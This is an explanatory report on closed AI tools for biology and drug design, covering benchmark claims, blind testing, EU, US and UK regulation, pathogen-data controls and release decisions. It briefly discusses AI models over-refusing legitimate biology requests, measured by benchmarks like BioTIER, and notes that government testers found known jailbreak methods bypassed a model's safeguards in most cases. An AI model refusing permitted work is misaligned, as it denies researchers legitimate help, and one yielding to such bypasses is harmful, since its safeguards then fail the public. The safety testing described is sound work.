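Isomorphic Labs' best example is cereblon, a protein that helps cells dispose of damaged proteins. For 15 years scientists knew of one main place on it where a drug could bind. A laboratory study in 2026 found another, hidden until a molecule opens it, and Isomorphic says IsoDDE located both from the protein's sequence alone. However, on the company's broader test of hidden pockets, IsoDDE scored only 0.17, against 0.10 for P2Rank, so a customer looking for a hidden pocket should expect a worse result than the one for cereblon.

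Isomorphic disclosed very little about how IsoDDE works. Michael Schaarschmidt, its director of machine learning, told Endpoints News that the gains came from a "combination of everything", including changes to the model's architecture, but gave no specifics. Pat Walters, a veteran of computational drug discovery, told Endpoints that leakage is very easy when training a model to predict a molecule's activity. He said the company had not described how it separated training data from test data, "so it's tough to gauge performance".

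Ramy Farid, chief executive of Schrödinger, which sells physics-based software, said the comparison with physics simulations lacked detail and "could easily lead to incorrect conclusions". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Isomorphic could answer him by publishing the settings it used.

Others were more enthusiastic. Mohammed AlQuraishi of the OpenFold project called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in a *Nature* news article that Scientific American reprinted as *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. He was especially impressed by its predictions for molecules very different from those it had trained on, but said that "we know nothing of the details". James Fraser of the University of California, San Francisco, told Endpoints News that the results had seemed far beyond those of other groups.

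The scientists disagree about whether private data explain the gains. Diego del Alamo of Takeda, a drug company, pointed out that Isomorphic had spent a long time seeking partnerships that might give it drugmakers' unpublished structures, so nobody outside knows how much those data helped. Gabriele Corso, whose company Boltz competes with Isomorphic, doubts that private data were essential because his own team is making progress with public data. The answer matters to buyers because, if the gains came from private data, IsoDDE may do best on the kinds of protein that Isomorphic's partners have already studied.

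Even a partner may not get the version of IsoDDE described in the report. Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, told *Nature* that the company has other versions, including some for work with partners, that use different data. A drug company negotiating with Isomorphic should ask for results from the version it would use.

Laboratory evidence would help more than another benchmark. In October Jaderberg published a review of the company's first five years, claiming that laboratory experiments had confirmed IsoDDE's new molecules. According to 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！* (2026), an article in Chinese, his example of the engine improving a molecule involved a protein identified only as "Target D". Such secrecy is normal for a drug company at this stage, but outsiders can't repeat an experiment on an unnamed target, so the claim rests on Isomorphic's word. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* says that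 the benchmark results have not been independently replicated and that nobody has yet taken an Isomorphic drug in a trial.

### Chai-2

Chai Discovery, the start-up behind Chai-1, reported laboratory results for its antibody designer, Chai-2, from the beginning. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (Chai Discovery Team, 2025) describes using Chai-2 to design up to 20 antibodies or nanobodies against each of 52 targets. The company found that 16% of the designs bound, more than 100 times the rate of earlier computational methods. Going from design to laboratory results took under two weeks.

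These results are harder to inflate through leakage, because the laboratory measures whether a new protein sticks to its target, regardless of what the model has memorised. But a weak binder may count as a hit under one threshold and not under another, and a developer can choose targets that suit its model.

Chai Discovery announced a hit rate "close to 20%" in its press release and said almost half of roughly 50 targets gave hits. With 20 designs for each of 52 targets, or 1,040 designs in total, the difference between 16% and 20% is about 42 binders. The two figures may count different kinds of design. A buyer can find out by asking for a list of every design tested, with its result.

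The share of targets with hits is more useful to a buyer than the average hit rate. If every design had the same 16% chance of binding, a set of 20 would contain at least one binder 97% of the time. Only about half of the targets yielded a binder, so the successes must have clustered on the easier targets. A customer with a single target can expect roughly even odds of finding a binder in the first 20 designs. On the targets where Chai-2 succeeded, about a third of its designs probably worked.

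Outside scientists have had little opportunity to judge Chai-2. Endpoints News listed it with Nabla Bio's JAM and Iambic's NeuralPLexer3 as recent models whose developers keep them proprietary, which makes them harder to compare. A laboratory can't evaluate Chai-2 by testing Chai-1, the company's open model, because Chai-1 predicts structures and does not design antibodies.

### OpenAI's LifeSciBench

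A company that sells a general research model faces another problem, because no single measurement shows whether the model's advice about an experiment is good. OpenAI built its own test, LifeSciBench, in which experts judge the models' work. Expert judgement suits such tasks better than automatic scoring, since a scientist can recognise a sound plan that differs from the reference answer. But OpenAI also chose the tasks and what counts as good work, and its published comparison leaves out Anthropic's models.

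The benchmark is reasonable evidence that one OpenAI model does better than another on tasks that OpenAI thinks matter. It can't show that OpenAI has the best model for the life sciences, because it leaves out Claude, and Anthropic sells Claude Science to the same laboratories. There may be an innocent reason. If Claude refused many of the biology questions, for example, OpenAI might have thought the comparison unfair, though it could have reported the refusals separately.

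A laboratory can run a small comparison itself before choosing a model. It could give three models 20 tasks from its own recent work, remove the models' names from the answers and have a scientist spend ten minutes grading each answer. The grading would take ten hours, or $1,000 at $100 an hour. The result would be too rough to separate two similar models, but it would probably reveal a model that was clearly worse at the laboratory's kind of work.

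### Testing without publishing the weights

A blind prediction contest lets a developer show how accurate its model is without releasing it. CASP, which has run every two years since 1994, gives teams the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published. Independent assessors then compare the teams' predictions with the measurements. In 2020, months before DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code, the model achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100 at CASP, a result scientists could believe because the competitors had not seen the measured structures.

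IsoDDE's CASP16 score is weaker evidence because Isomorphic apparently ran the test after the answers were out. The contest took place in 2024, and the company published its score in 2026. It may have run the test honestly, but readers have to trust that the answers were not in the training data. Entering the next contest would remove that doubt. Teams can also prepare their entries by hand, so a developer that sells a hosted tool should enter the same automatic version that its customers use.

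An independent laboratory can do the same for designed molecules. In Adaptyv Bio's Nipah virus contest, entrants supplied only their designs. BoltzGen did much worse there than expected from its developers' results on other targets.

Chai Discovery could invite a similar test. An outside scientist would choose the targets, Chai would send 20 designs for each, and a laboratory would publish every result. About half of Chai's own targets yielded no successful designs, so a test on one target could easily fail even if the company's claims were true. With five targets, the chance of all five failing in that case would be about 3%. Testing all 100 designs would cost $15,000 at $150 each.

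Independent binding tests can tell a buyer whether a design tool does its job, but they leave open the hardest question, which is whether the project will produce a medicine. Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* explains why with an analogy from Daphne Koller, the founder of the drug developer Insitro, who compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. According to the article, most drugs that fail in trials bind their targets well, but the targets turn out to be the wrong ones.

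Evaluator access means letting chosen outsiders use the tool on their own cases. In the blog post *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*, the researcher amorehead argues that third parties can't verify Isomorphic's claims without an API to run the model. A handful of temporary accounts would be enough, so the API needn't be open to everyone. *Nature* could have asked for evaluator access when it published AlphaFold 3 without code.

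Governments have tested closed general-purpose models. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including its abilities in biology, before its release. The American institute found that publicly known methods of bypassing the model's built-in safeguards worked in most cases. Anthropic did not have to publish the model's weights for these tests.

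Evaluators of a structure predictor need structures that the developer has never seen. Drug companies have plenty, but Isomorphic seeks data from drug companies, so an evaluator should first confirm that Isomorphic has not received the structures it plans to use. The evaluator should also insist on the right to publish a bad result, and its staff should not co-author the developer's paper, the way some of Kosmos's evaluators did.

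Outside tests of a closed tool stay useful longer if the developer gives each version a permanent name and keeps it running, because a scientist can then repeat an analysis a year later and get a comparable result. Edison keeps Kosmos Legacy, the version tested in the accuracy study, available, but only for a limited time. A developer that can't afford to run an old version for years could announce its retirement six months ahead, which would give authors time to finish their revisions.

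A developer can also deposit a copy of its tool with a third party, such as an archive or a national laboratory, which would keep it private and run it if a dispute arose. No company seems to have publicly done this with the weights of a closed design model. Isomorphic has deposited only its technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (Isomorphic Labs Team, 2026), on the public archive Zenodo. The record lists a version number, a date and a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Isomorphic's web page cites a different Zenodo record, so there may be a later version, and anyone quoting the figures should say which version they used.

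The same method works for a model. A company could publish the checksum of the model's weights with its results and show an evaluator, perhaps years later, that the file under test is the one it described. This is free and reveals nothing about the model. It would stop a company from substituting a better model for the retest, but it wouldn't prove that the original results were right.

### Questions for a buyer or a journal

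- Which version produced the published results, and will customers get that version?
- Where did the training data come from, when do they end, and how did the developer remove close relatives of the test cases?
- How many targets and designs did the developer test in total, including those missing from the paper?
- Who ran the competing tools, and did each get the same number of attempts?
- Which obvious competitor is missing from the comparison?
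- Which laboratory made the measurements, and what did it count as a success?
- Could reviewers or evaluators run the tool on cases they chose, and may they publish what they found?
- How long will the developer keep the tested version available?

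## Meeting legal duties

A company that sells a biological design tool has few legal duties specific to AI. Most AI rules apply to large general-purpose models, such as the language model behind an AI scientist, and probably don't cover most protein models. Ordinary law on contracts, privacy and medicines still applies to both kinds of model.

### When a model is general-purpose in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it and offers it in Europe. Article 3(63) defines such a model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. Providers must give information to companies that build on the model and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If a model carries what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must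 also assess and reduce dangers such as the model helping someone make biological weapons.

The Act doesn't define how general a model has to be, so the European Commission published guidelines in July 2025. According to the Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

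The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains that the guidelines are not binding and the criterion is only indicative. A speech transcriber is too narrow to count as a general-purpose model even if it passes the threshold, and a model below the threshold can still count if it is general enough.

Most design tools probably fall outside the definition. AlphaFold 3 predicts structures and BoltzGen designs binders, and neither writes text. The guidelines also give models trained specifically to simulate physical systems as an example of what the definition excludes.

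ESM3 is harder to classify because it works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins, and can do several jobs. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared it with the Act's criteria and found support both for and against classifying it as general-purpose. Recital 98, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, describes models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. Even the smallest ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters, seems to fit. But Recital 99 gives only text, audio, images and video as examples, and the guidelines emphasise language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

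Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, argues that the Commission could include such models without new legislation. One way would be to decide that protein sequences are a kind of language. This stretches a metaphor too far, since a protein model can't explain to a novice how to run an experiment. Her other suggestion, to use the guidelines' exception for unusually general models, is better. She would extend it to some narrow models because the output of one can feed another, but that is true of much scientific software.

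If ESM3 did count as general-purpose, the Commission could also designate it as carrying systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, but the Commission can designate smaller models, and the criteria in Annex XIII mention biological sequences. Because the Commission can't designate a model that is not general-purpose, Qureshi and colleagues suggest revising the guidelines, or amending the Act so that a dangerous specialised model can qualify directly. Revising the guidelines would be much quicker.

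### Who is responsible for an AI scientist

An AI scientist usually runs on a general-purpose language model. If one company supplies the model and another builds the product, the supplier has the duties of a model provider and the builder has the duties of a system provider. A company like Edison, which adapts models for Kosmos, could also become a model provider if it modified a model enough.

The Commission's test is whether a modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations (about 3.3 × 10^22), or a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk. Fine-tuning a model on one drug company's data is unlikely to come near either threshold.

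OpenAI has a weaker case for calling GPT-Rosalind-6 a specialised model. If it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, restricting access to approved biologists does not make it specialised.

Keeping the weights private doesn't avoid the duties either. Freshfields notes that a provider can place a model on the EU market through an API, a chatbot on a web page or a copy on a customer's computers, whether or not the customer pays. Internal use can also count if it is essential to a service for others. If a company's private drug design engine were general-purpose, using it in work for partners might therefore bring it under the Act.

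Providers of some open models are exempt from part of the duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. To qualify, the licence must let people use, modify and share the model for any purpose, and the developer can't make money from the model itself. A licence that is free for academics but not for companies does not qualify, so EvolutionaryScale's terms for the open ESM3 would fail. An MIT-licensed model could still qualify if it came with an optional paid service.

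The Commission allows proportionate licence terms that forbid dangerous uses, and reasonable security checks on users. A developer can therefore impose some safety restrictions and keep the exemption.

### Does the research exemption cover a paid product?

Article 2(6), quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI models and systems developed and put into service only for scientific research and development. The wording has no condition on price. A model that a university builds only for its own experiments should qualify, and a company that sells a protein design tool only to research laboratories can argue that the tool does too.

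However, under Recital 25, as reproduced on the AI Act Explorer website, other AI systems remain covered even if people use them for research. The exemption therefore doesn't apply to Claude Science, because Anthropic developed Claude for many purposes. The recital exempts product-oriented work on AI only until a company puts the product on the market. Hopkins reads the exemption narrowly and thinks that the large ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale sold, falls outside it.

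The exemption therefore offers weak protection for a paid tool, especially if customers use it to develop medicines. It matters most for models like ESM3 that might count as general-purpose, because the general-purpose duties don't apply to tools that clearly aren't. A seller that plans to rely on the exemption should get legal advice and keep evidence that it built and sold the tool only for research. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding interpretation.

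### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model and require the provider to change the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal order does little to stop people from using weights they have already downloaded.

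Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. ESM3 came out in 2024, so its provider would have that extra time if the Commission decided the model was general-purpose. The Commission would not expect the provider to retrain the model if that were technically impossible or disproportionately expensive.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July and postponed the separate duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties seldom apply to a tool that designs molecules, but a company that adapts its tool for medical diagnosis should check them.

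### The proposed Biotech Act

The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) is still a proposal. A committee of Austria's upper house debated it on 7 October 2026, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026). All parties broadly supported its aims, though one member cited a warning from the Austrian provinces about giving the Commission more power. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) expected a second proposal, on industrial biotechnology, later in the year.

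White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* reports that the first proposal would require sellers to screen and report on certain high-risk products and on benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. National screening rules differ or don't exist, which raises companies' costs and weakens prevention, according to the text on IPEX, a document exchange for EU parliaments.

For AI, White & Case describes an advisory group that would monitor emerging risks, including those from biological models. This is much weaker than a duty to assess a tool before release. A design company's customers would notice the proposal's effects first, when they order DNA or buy a synthesiser. A company that sells both software and DNA could itself have duties.

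### The United States after Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the closest the US federal government came to supervising biological models directly. It required agencies to assess AI-related biosecurity risks and develop standards for screening DNA orders. It also set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Peppin et al., 2025). Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* gives that threshold as 10^23 operations and reports that xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein language model, exceeded it by a factor of six.

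President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, and Executive Order 14179 then made it federal policy to remove barriers to AI development. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 American and four British policies relevant to protein engineering and found none with an enforceable rule that applies when a model produces a design, before anyone makes physical material. The review came out of a hackathon in April 2026 and had no independent legal check, so a company shouldn't treat it as legal advice.

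The federal rules on DNA synthesis are changing. The government issued guidance for DNA companies in 2023 and a screening framework in 2024. In 2025, Executive Order 14292 ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, along with a policy on dual-use research. A laboratory with federal funding should ask its funder which version now applies. Both the guidance and the framework cover DNA orders, so neither requires the maker of a design tool to screen its users' sequences.

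Export law might matter to a company with foreign customers. Manlangit and colleagues found that the Commerce Control List, the main US list of controlled dual-use goods, covers some biological items but does not clearly cover model weights or general protein design software. A tool specialised for a listed pathogen or toxin needs closer review than a general one.

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a foundation model, a broadly capable AI model, using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliated companies. The law is meant for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which also sell research tools to biologists. A start-up that only sells protein designs is far below both thresholds.

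New York modelled its RAISE Act closely on California's law. Illinois has its own law for frontier developers. A company near California's thresholds should check the definitions and start dates in all three states.

### The United Kingdom

The UK government's 2024 screening guidance for synthetic DNA is voluntary and covers companies that make or supply the DNA. It places no duty on sellers of design software. A British developer that also makes DNA for its customers should still follow the guidance, since large customers may ask whether it does.

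The government's biological security strategy and a 2025 progress report recognise the risk of misuse, according to Manlangit and colleagues, but neither gives developers enforceable duties. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a review of British AI regulation, considers how the government could identify the riskiest design tools and require developers to assess them and add safeguards, such as limiting full access to researchers with relevant expertise. Vetting users, which is now voluntary, would become a legal duty.

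A British company with customers in the EU also has to consider the AI Act.

### Why compute thresholds miss small models

The largest ESM3 model, with 98 billion parameters, is one of the few design models trained with enough computation to compare with thresholds written for language models. Training it took over 10^24 operations, according to Biohub's *ESM3*. The table uses 10^24.

| Threshold | Operations | The largest ESM3 |
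|---|---|---|
| Revoked US order, biological models | 10^23 | 10 times the threshold |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 | 10 times the threshold, but it doesn't generate human language |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | A tenth of the threshold |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | A hundredth of the threshold |

Qureshi and colleagues give about the same figure for the smallest ESM3, which appears to be a mistake. Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters and the amount of data. If the small model had trained on as much data as the large one, it would have needed about 1.4/98 of the computation, or roughly 1.5 × 10^22 operations. This is below the lowest threshold in the table, so the revoked US rule would have required the developer to report the hosted version of ESM3 but not the open version, which anyone can run without supervision.

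RoseTTAFold took even less computation to train. Its four weeks of training on eight graphics processors took about 2 × 10^21 operations, assuming a generous 10^14 operations a second for each processor. California's threshold is about 50,000 times higher.

A compute threshold makes some sense for general language models, because those that use more computation can usually do more things, including dangerous ones. But a small biological model can be very good at one dangerous task if it trains on the right measurements. General-purpose models, a category that includes leading language models, make up only about 13% of the database described in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. A smaller group of models predicts the properties of pathogens, such as how easily a virus spreads, and Epoch AI considers these models particularly relevant to biosecurity.

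Lowering the threshold to 10^21 operations would cover RoseTTAFold and many harmless academic models, and a developer could still stay under it by fine-tuning an existing model on dangerous data. A regulator would do better to consider what a model can do and what data it was trained on.

### Controlling the riskiest data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting a small part of the data that a dangerous model would need. Computing is easy to rent, but measuring how changes to a virus affect its behaviour takes skill, money and a laboratory. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on such data at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on early rules for genetic engineering.

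The proposal rests on early evidence that training data affect how well a model handles viruses. ESM3 did worse on virus-related tests when its developers left out viral proteins. The DNA model Evo 2 did poorly at predicting the effects of changes in human viruses after its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect people, and it became better at modelling viruses it had not seen and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

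Bloomfield and colleagues sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The names resemble those of laboratory safety levels, but the two systems are unrelated.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Open to everyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and limits on downloads |
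| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics infect new species or avoid detection | Verified identity, with hardware security keys |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for a particular use, in a secure environment |
| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms | Advance screening of users and the closest supervision |

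At the two highest levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data and runs their code. They could take out only results that had passed a check. English health researchers already use one such system, OpenSAFELY, to analyse medical records without downloading them.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose barring developers from removing the raw weights of models trained on highly hazardous data from the secure system. A company that used such data might then have to offer the model from inside that system, even if it preferred to release it another way.

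A Pathogen Data Board, independent of the agencies that fund research, would write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. Unlike many US research policies, the rules would cover companies as well as federally funded laboratories. If Congress did not act quickly, agencies such as the National Institutes of Health could start with rules for the researchers they fund.

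The main objection is that much of the data is already public. The proposal covers only new data, so anyone could still train on the viral sequences in existing archives. This leaves little to protect at level 1. The case for the proposal is stronger at levels 3 and 4, where new measurements might give a model an ability it couldn't get from public data.

Even there, the benefit depends on models needing laboratory measurements to predict how a virus behaves, an assumption that Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and if larger models can do this well for dangerous viruses, the framework will need revision. Researchers could test the assumption by training the same model with and without a particular type of data and comparing the results, and they should do so before Congress writes detailed tiers into law.

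The categories could also cover useful work. To design treatments, companies need to measure how strongly antibodies bind proteins from potential pandemic viruses, and Level 4 may include those measurements. New results from a contest like Adaptyv Bio's on the Nipah virus could fall under the higher levels if the board defined those levels broadly. The board would need to specify virus families and amounts of data, as Bloomfield and colleagues recommend, so that a laboratory testing 50 antibodies doesn't face the same rules as one measuring thousands of viral variants.

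Delay is another drawback. Committees at the National Institutes of Health have sometimes taken months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions. Fixed deadlines and appeals would help only if the board had enough staff to meet the deadlines and hear the appeals. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a serious ongoing outbreak, but scientists also need to study viruses before they cause outbreaks.

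The secure systems would be expensive because they need enough computing power to train AI models, and existing ones have not been shown to support large training runs. Under the proposal, Congress would pay for a shared platform, and users' fees would cover some of the running costs. A small biotechnology company could afford the platform only if those fees stayed low.

Some of the proposed security methods are also immature. Hidden markers in sequence data may not survive editing or laboratory work, and keeping data hidden throughout a research project may be impossible.

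Other countries would need similar rules, because a laboratory abroad could publish the same measurements openly. Even so, a single country's funders could begin with the few grants that produce level 4 data, where the rules would affect only a small number of laboratories and delaying publication would do the least harm.

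## Judging whether a closed release reduces risk

The law seldom tells the developer of a biological design tool how to release it, so a journal, funder or buyer usually has only the developer's own explanation. Companies close tools to earn money, to prevent misuse or for both reasons, and the result can look the same from outside. An outsider can still judge what the restrictions achieve by answering five questions:

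- What harm could the tool add to what people can already do?
- Could a person whom the developer turns away use an open substitute?
- Would the restrictions stop that harm?
- Does anyone monitor what approved users do?
- What legitimate work do the restrictions prevent?

Closing a tool reduces misuse only as far as it stops people who would have caused harm and have no good alternative. If ten people would have misused an open tool, the developer's checks turn away eight of them, and six of those eight can do the same thing with another open model, then closing the tool stops two people, even though the checks turned away 80% of the misusers. Nobody will know these numbers for a real tool, but rough guesses can show that the availability of substitutes matters more than the checks.

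### Added harm and open substitutes

A tool can add harm by helping less skilled people do what experts already can, or by making possible an attack that nobody could carry out before. Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers the most immediate risk and counts open biological tools among the causes. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the British research group GovAI, argues that some of these tools could instead make deadlier attacks possible. The choice of controls depends on which risk a tool adds. A filter on a web page may stop a novice who can't run a model himself, but a skilled team would download one, so only control of the weights affects it.

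Chan and colleagues treat predicting a structure, designing a working protein, generating a whole genome and producing a hazardous organism as separate achievements. Novelty alone does not make a sequence dangerous, and a pathogen able to cause mass harm would need several other traits, such as spreading easily between people. An assessor should use laboratory results to judge which of these achievements a tool has reached, since a developer's announcement may describe what the developer hopes the tool will do.

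An open tool is a substitute for a closed one only if it performs as well on the harmful task, which may differ from the task in the published benchmark. Two protein models can be equally good at designing cancer drugs even though only one was trained on viral proteins. A substitute can also be a combination of products. According to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, general AI systems and biological tools may together create greater risks than either creates alone. An assessor should therefore consider what an open design model can do when an AI agent runs it.

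Developers can misuse the argument that releasing a tool adds little risk because similar tools are already public. If ten developers in turn each release a tool 5% better than the best public one, each can truthfully say that its tool added little, yet the last tool is 63% better than the best public tool at the start (1.05^10 = 1.63). A developer that relies on this argument should also compare its tool with what was public at a fixed earlier date, such as two years before.

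### Restrictions, monitoring and lost work

To tell whether a restriction targets harm or protects revenue, one can compare how it treats two applicants who pose the same danger but differ in commercial value. A university chemist and a company chemist who want to study the same molecule are equally dangerous, so a restriction that admits only the university chemist is commercial. A restriction serves security if it treats both chemists alike but excludes someone who can't explain a request about a dangerous virus.

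If the tool is hosted, an assessor should ask the host who reads the alerts and how many accounts it has closed, because a host that can't answer probably has logs that nobody reads.

Legitimate work lost to restrictions is easiest to measure for language models, because they refuse requests openly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark that scores both whether a model refuses unsafe biological requests and whether it permits safe ones. Both scores are needed because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on unsafe requests. For a design tool, evaluators could ask scientists which projects they dropped or moved to another tool because of the restrictions.

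### AlphaFold 3, GPT-Rosalind and Biohub's models

The table applies the five questions to AlphaFold 3 as Google DeepMind first offered it in May 2024, to OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, and to the protein models that Biohub released in May 2026.

| | AlphaFold 3 | GPT-Rosalind-6 | Biohub's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added harm | Small, by its developers' account | Answers to some sensitive questions that the general model refuses | New binding proteins; Biohub tested how far the models help with tasks relevant to misuse |
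| Open substitute | None at first; a free equivalent for companies after about six months | Open-weight language models without their refusals, though these may be less capable | Several open design tools |
| Target of the restrictions | Drug companies and new drug molecules | Organisations without a research purpose or safety controls | Sequences of controlled pathogens and toxins, but only on Biohub's platform |
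| Monitoring | Possible on the server | OpenAI, with stricter monitoring for its lower tier | Filters on the platform; none for downloaded copies |
| Legitimate work prevented | Commercial drug research, large studies and independent checks | Work at organisations that OpenAI has not approved, and requests that the model still refuses | Very little |

AlphaFold 3 is the clearest commercial case. Its access limits kept out a drug company with a biosafety department, while any academic could use the server. When Google DeepMind later offered the weights, applicants had to state who they were and where they worked, but not what they planned to do. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, list AlphaFold 3 among the powerful models that tend to have more safeguards than others. They share the details only on request, so the public can't tell what those safeguards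 stop.

Some of the limits may still have helped security by accident. The server's fixed list of ligands stopped chemists from testing new drug candidates, and would also have stopped someone from testing how a new poison fits a human protein. The daily quota made large screens impractical for both. By keeping the weights, Google DeepMind also kept the option of adding a check or closing the server. So commercial and security restrictions have the same effect when they limit what users can enter, how much they can run and whether they get a copy of the weights. They differ in whom they exclude, because commercial restrictions have to keep out companies with money, which are usually among the safest users.

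GPT-Rosalind is closer to a real security restriction. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, Yunyun Wang, who leads the product at OpenAI, said access was limited to maximise use while reducing the potential for misuse. Evidence on who benefits from language models gives this approach some support. Chan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 153 people in which models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' completion of laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of computer-based, biosecurity-relevant tasks, however, novices with a language model were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. If language models help novices mainly with digital work, it makes sense to keep refusals in the general product and relax them for vetted organisations, whose staff already have the skills.

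Vetted users could still do harm, though. An expert gains mostly speed and help with troubleshooting, and an insider at an approved company could misuse both. Compared with OpenAI selling only its general model, GPT-Rosalind-6 slightly increases the risk and lets more legitimate work go ahead. It reduces risk only compared with giving everyone the version with fewer refusals, which OpenAI would probably have to consider if it couldn't vet customers and too many biologists complained.

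The vetting also lets OpenAI charge about 50% more for what is reportedly the same model. Academic laboratories on the sponsored plan still have to qualify, which suggests that money is not the vetting's main purpose. But security doesn't easily explain why the plan is open only to universities in the United States, since a laboratory in Toronto is no more dangerous than one in Boston. OpenAI more likely limits the plan because of its cost. To check the vetting's scientific value, an outside group could run both models on a benchmark like BioTIER and count how many of the requests that only GPT-Rosalind-6 answers are safe.

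Biohub published its models' weights, but it also described a safety review, which few developers of biological models do. According to *A world model of protein biology*, the page that accompanies the code, Biohub's safety team assessed the language model, the structure predictor, the protein atlas, the binder design system and a set of tools for interpreting the language model. The team considered both accidents and deliberate misuse, and looked at comparable models that were already open. Before the release, Biohub also measured how much the models would help with specific tasks relevant to misuse, and it reports those tests in an appendix to its preprint.

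Biohub then released all five components. This is easy to defend if the models add little to BoltzGen and similar open tools. But Biohub says that its binders worked in the laboratory and had minimal similarity to sequences in public databases. Both count towards a higher rating in Carter and Butchello's framework, and a strict reading might put the binder design system at their third level, where only vetted users would get the weights. The case for open release therefore depends largely on whether the existing open tools are adequate substitutes. That case would be easier to judge if Biohub had said beforehand what test result would make it withhold a component.

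Biohub's free hosted platform blocks keywords and sequences that correspond to controlled pathogens and toxins, and researchers with a legitimate need can request elevated access. Anyone the filter stops can download the same model and run it unfiltered. The filter is still useful against people who can't set up the software, but AI agents that install and run models will make that group smaller.

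### How common openness and safeguards are

An assessor is more likely to find a substitute in a field where most developers publish their tools. Two groups have counted how many do. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience built the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, published in 2025. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the team found 1,131 tools, of which 890 came from the literature, 196 from experts and 45 from targeted searches. Chan and colleagues give 1,107, which seems to be an earlier or corrected count. The team shortlisted 367 tools with potential frontier capabilities, then chose 57 for close assessment, with a balance of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities.

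RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 57 tools on what a malicious user could do with them and on their maturity and availability. It classed 13 as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning they need individual follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open.

These numbers are a warning about particular tools, but weak evidence about the whole field. The team chose the 57 tools partly because they were advanced, so the share of all biological tools that are dangerous may not be 23%. The Red group has only 13 tools, so reclassifying two as closed or open could move the open share from 62% to 46% or 77%. More than half of the 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so the list is probably already out of date.

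Manlangit and colleagues point out that the index does not name the 57 tools. Naming them would give a malicious reader a list of the best ones, but without the names a developer can't look up whether a dangerous open substitute for its own tool exists. RAND is working on a successor that will follow new tools as they appear, publish summaries and show the details only to trusted government users. It will include a calculator that estimates risk from the model characteristics and release plan a developer enters.

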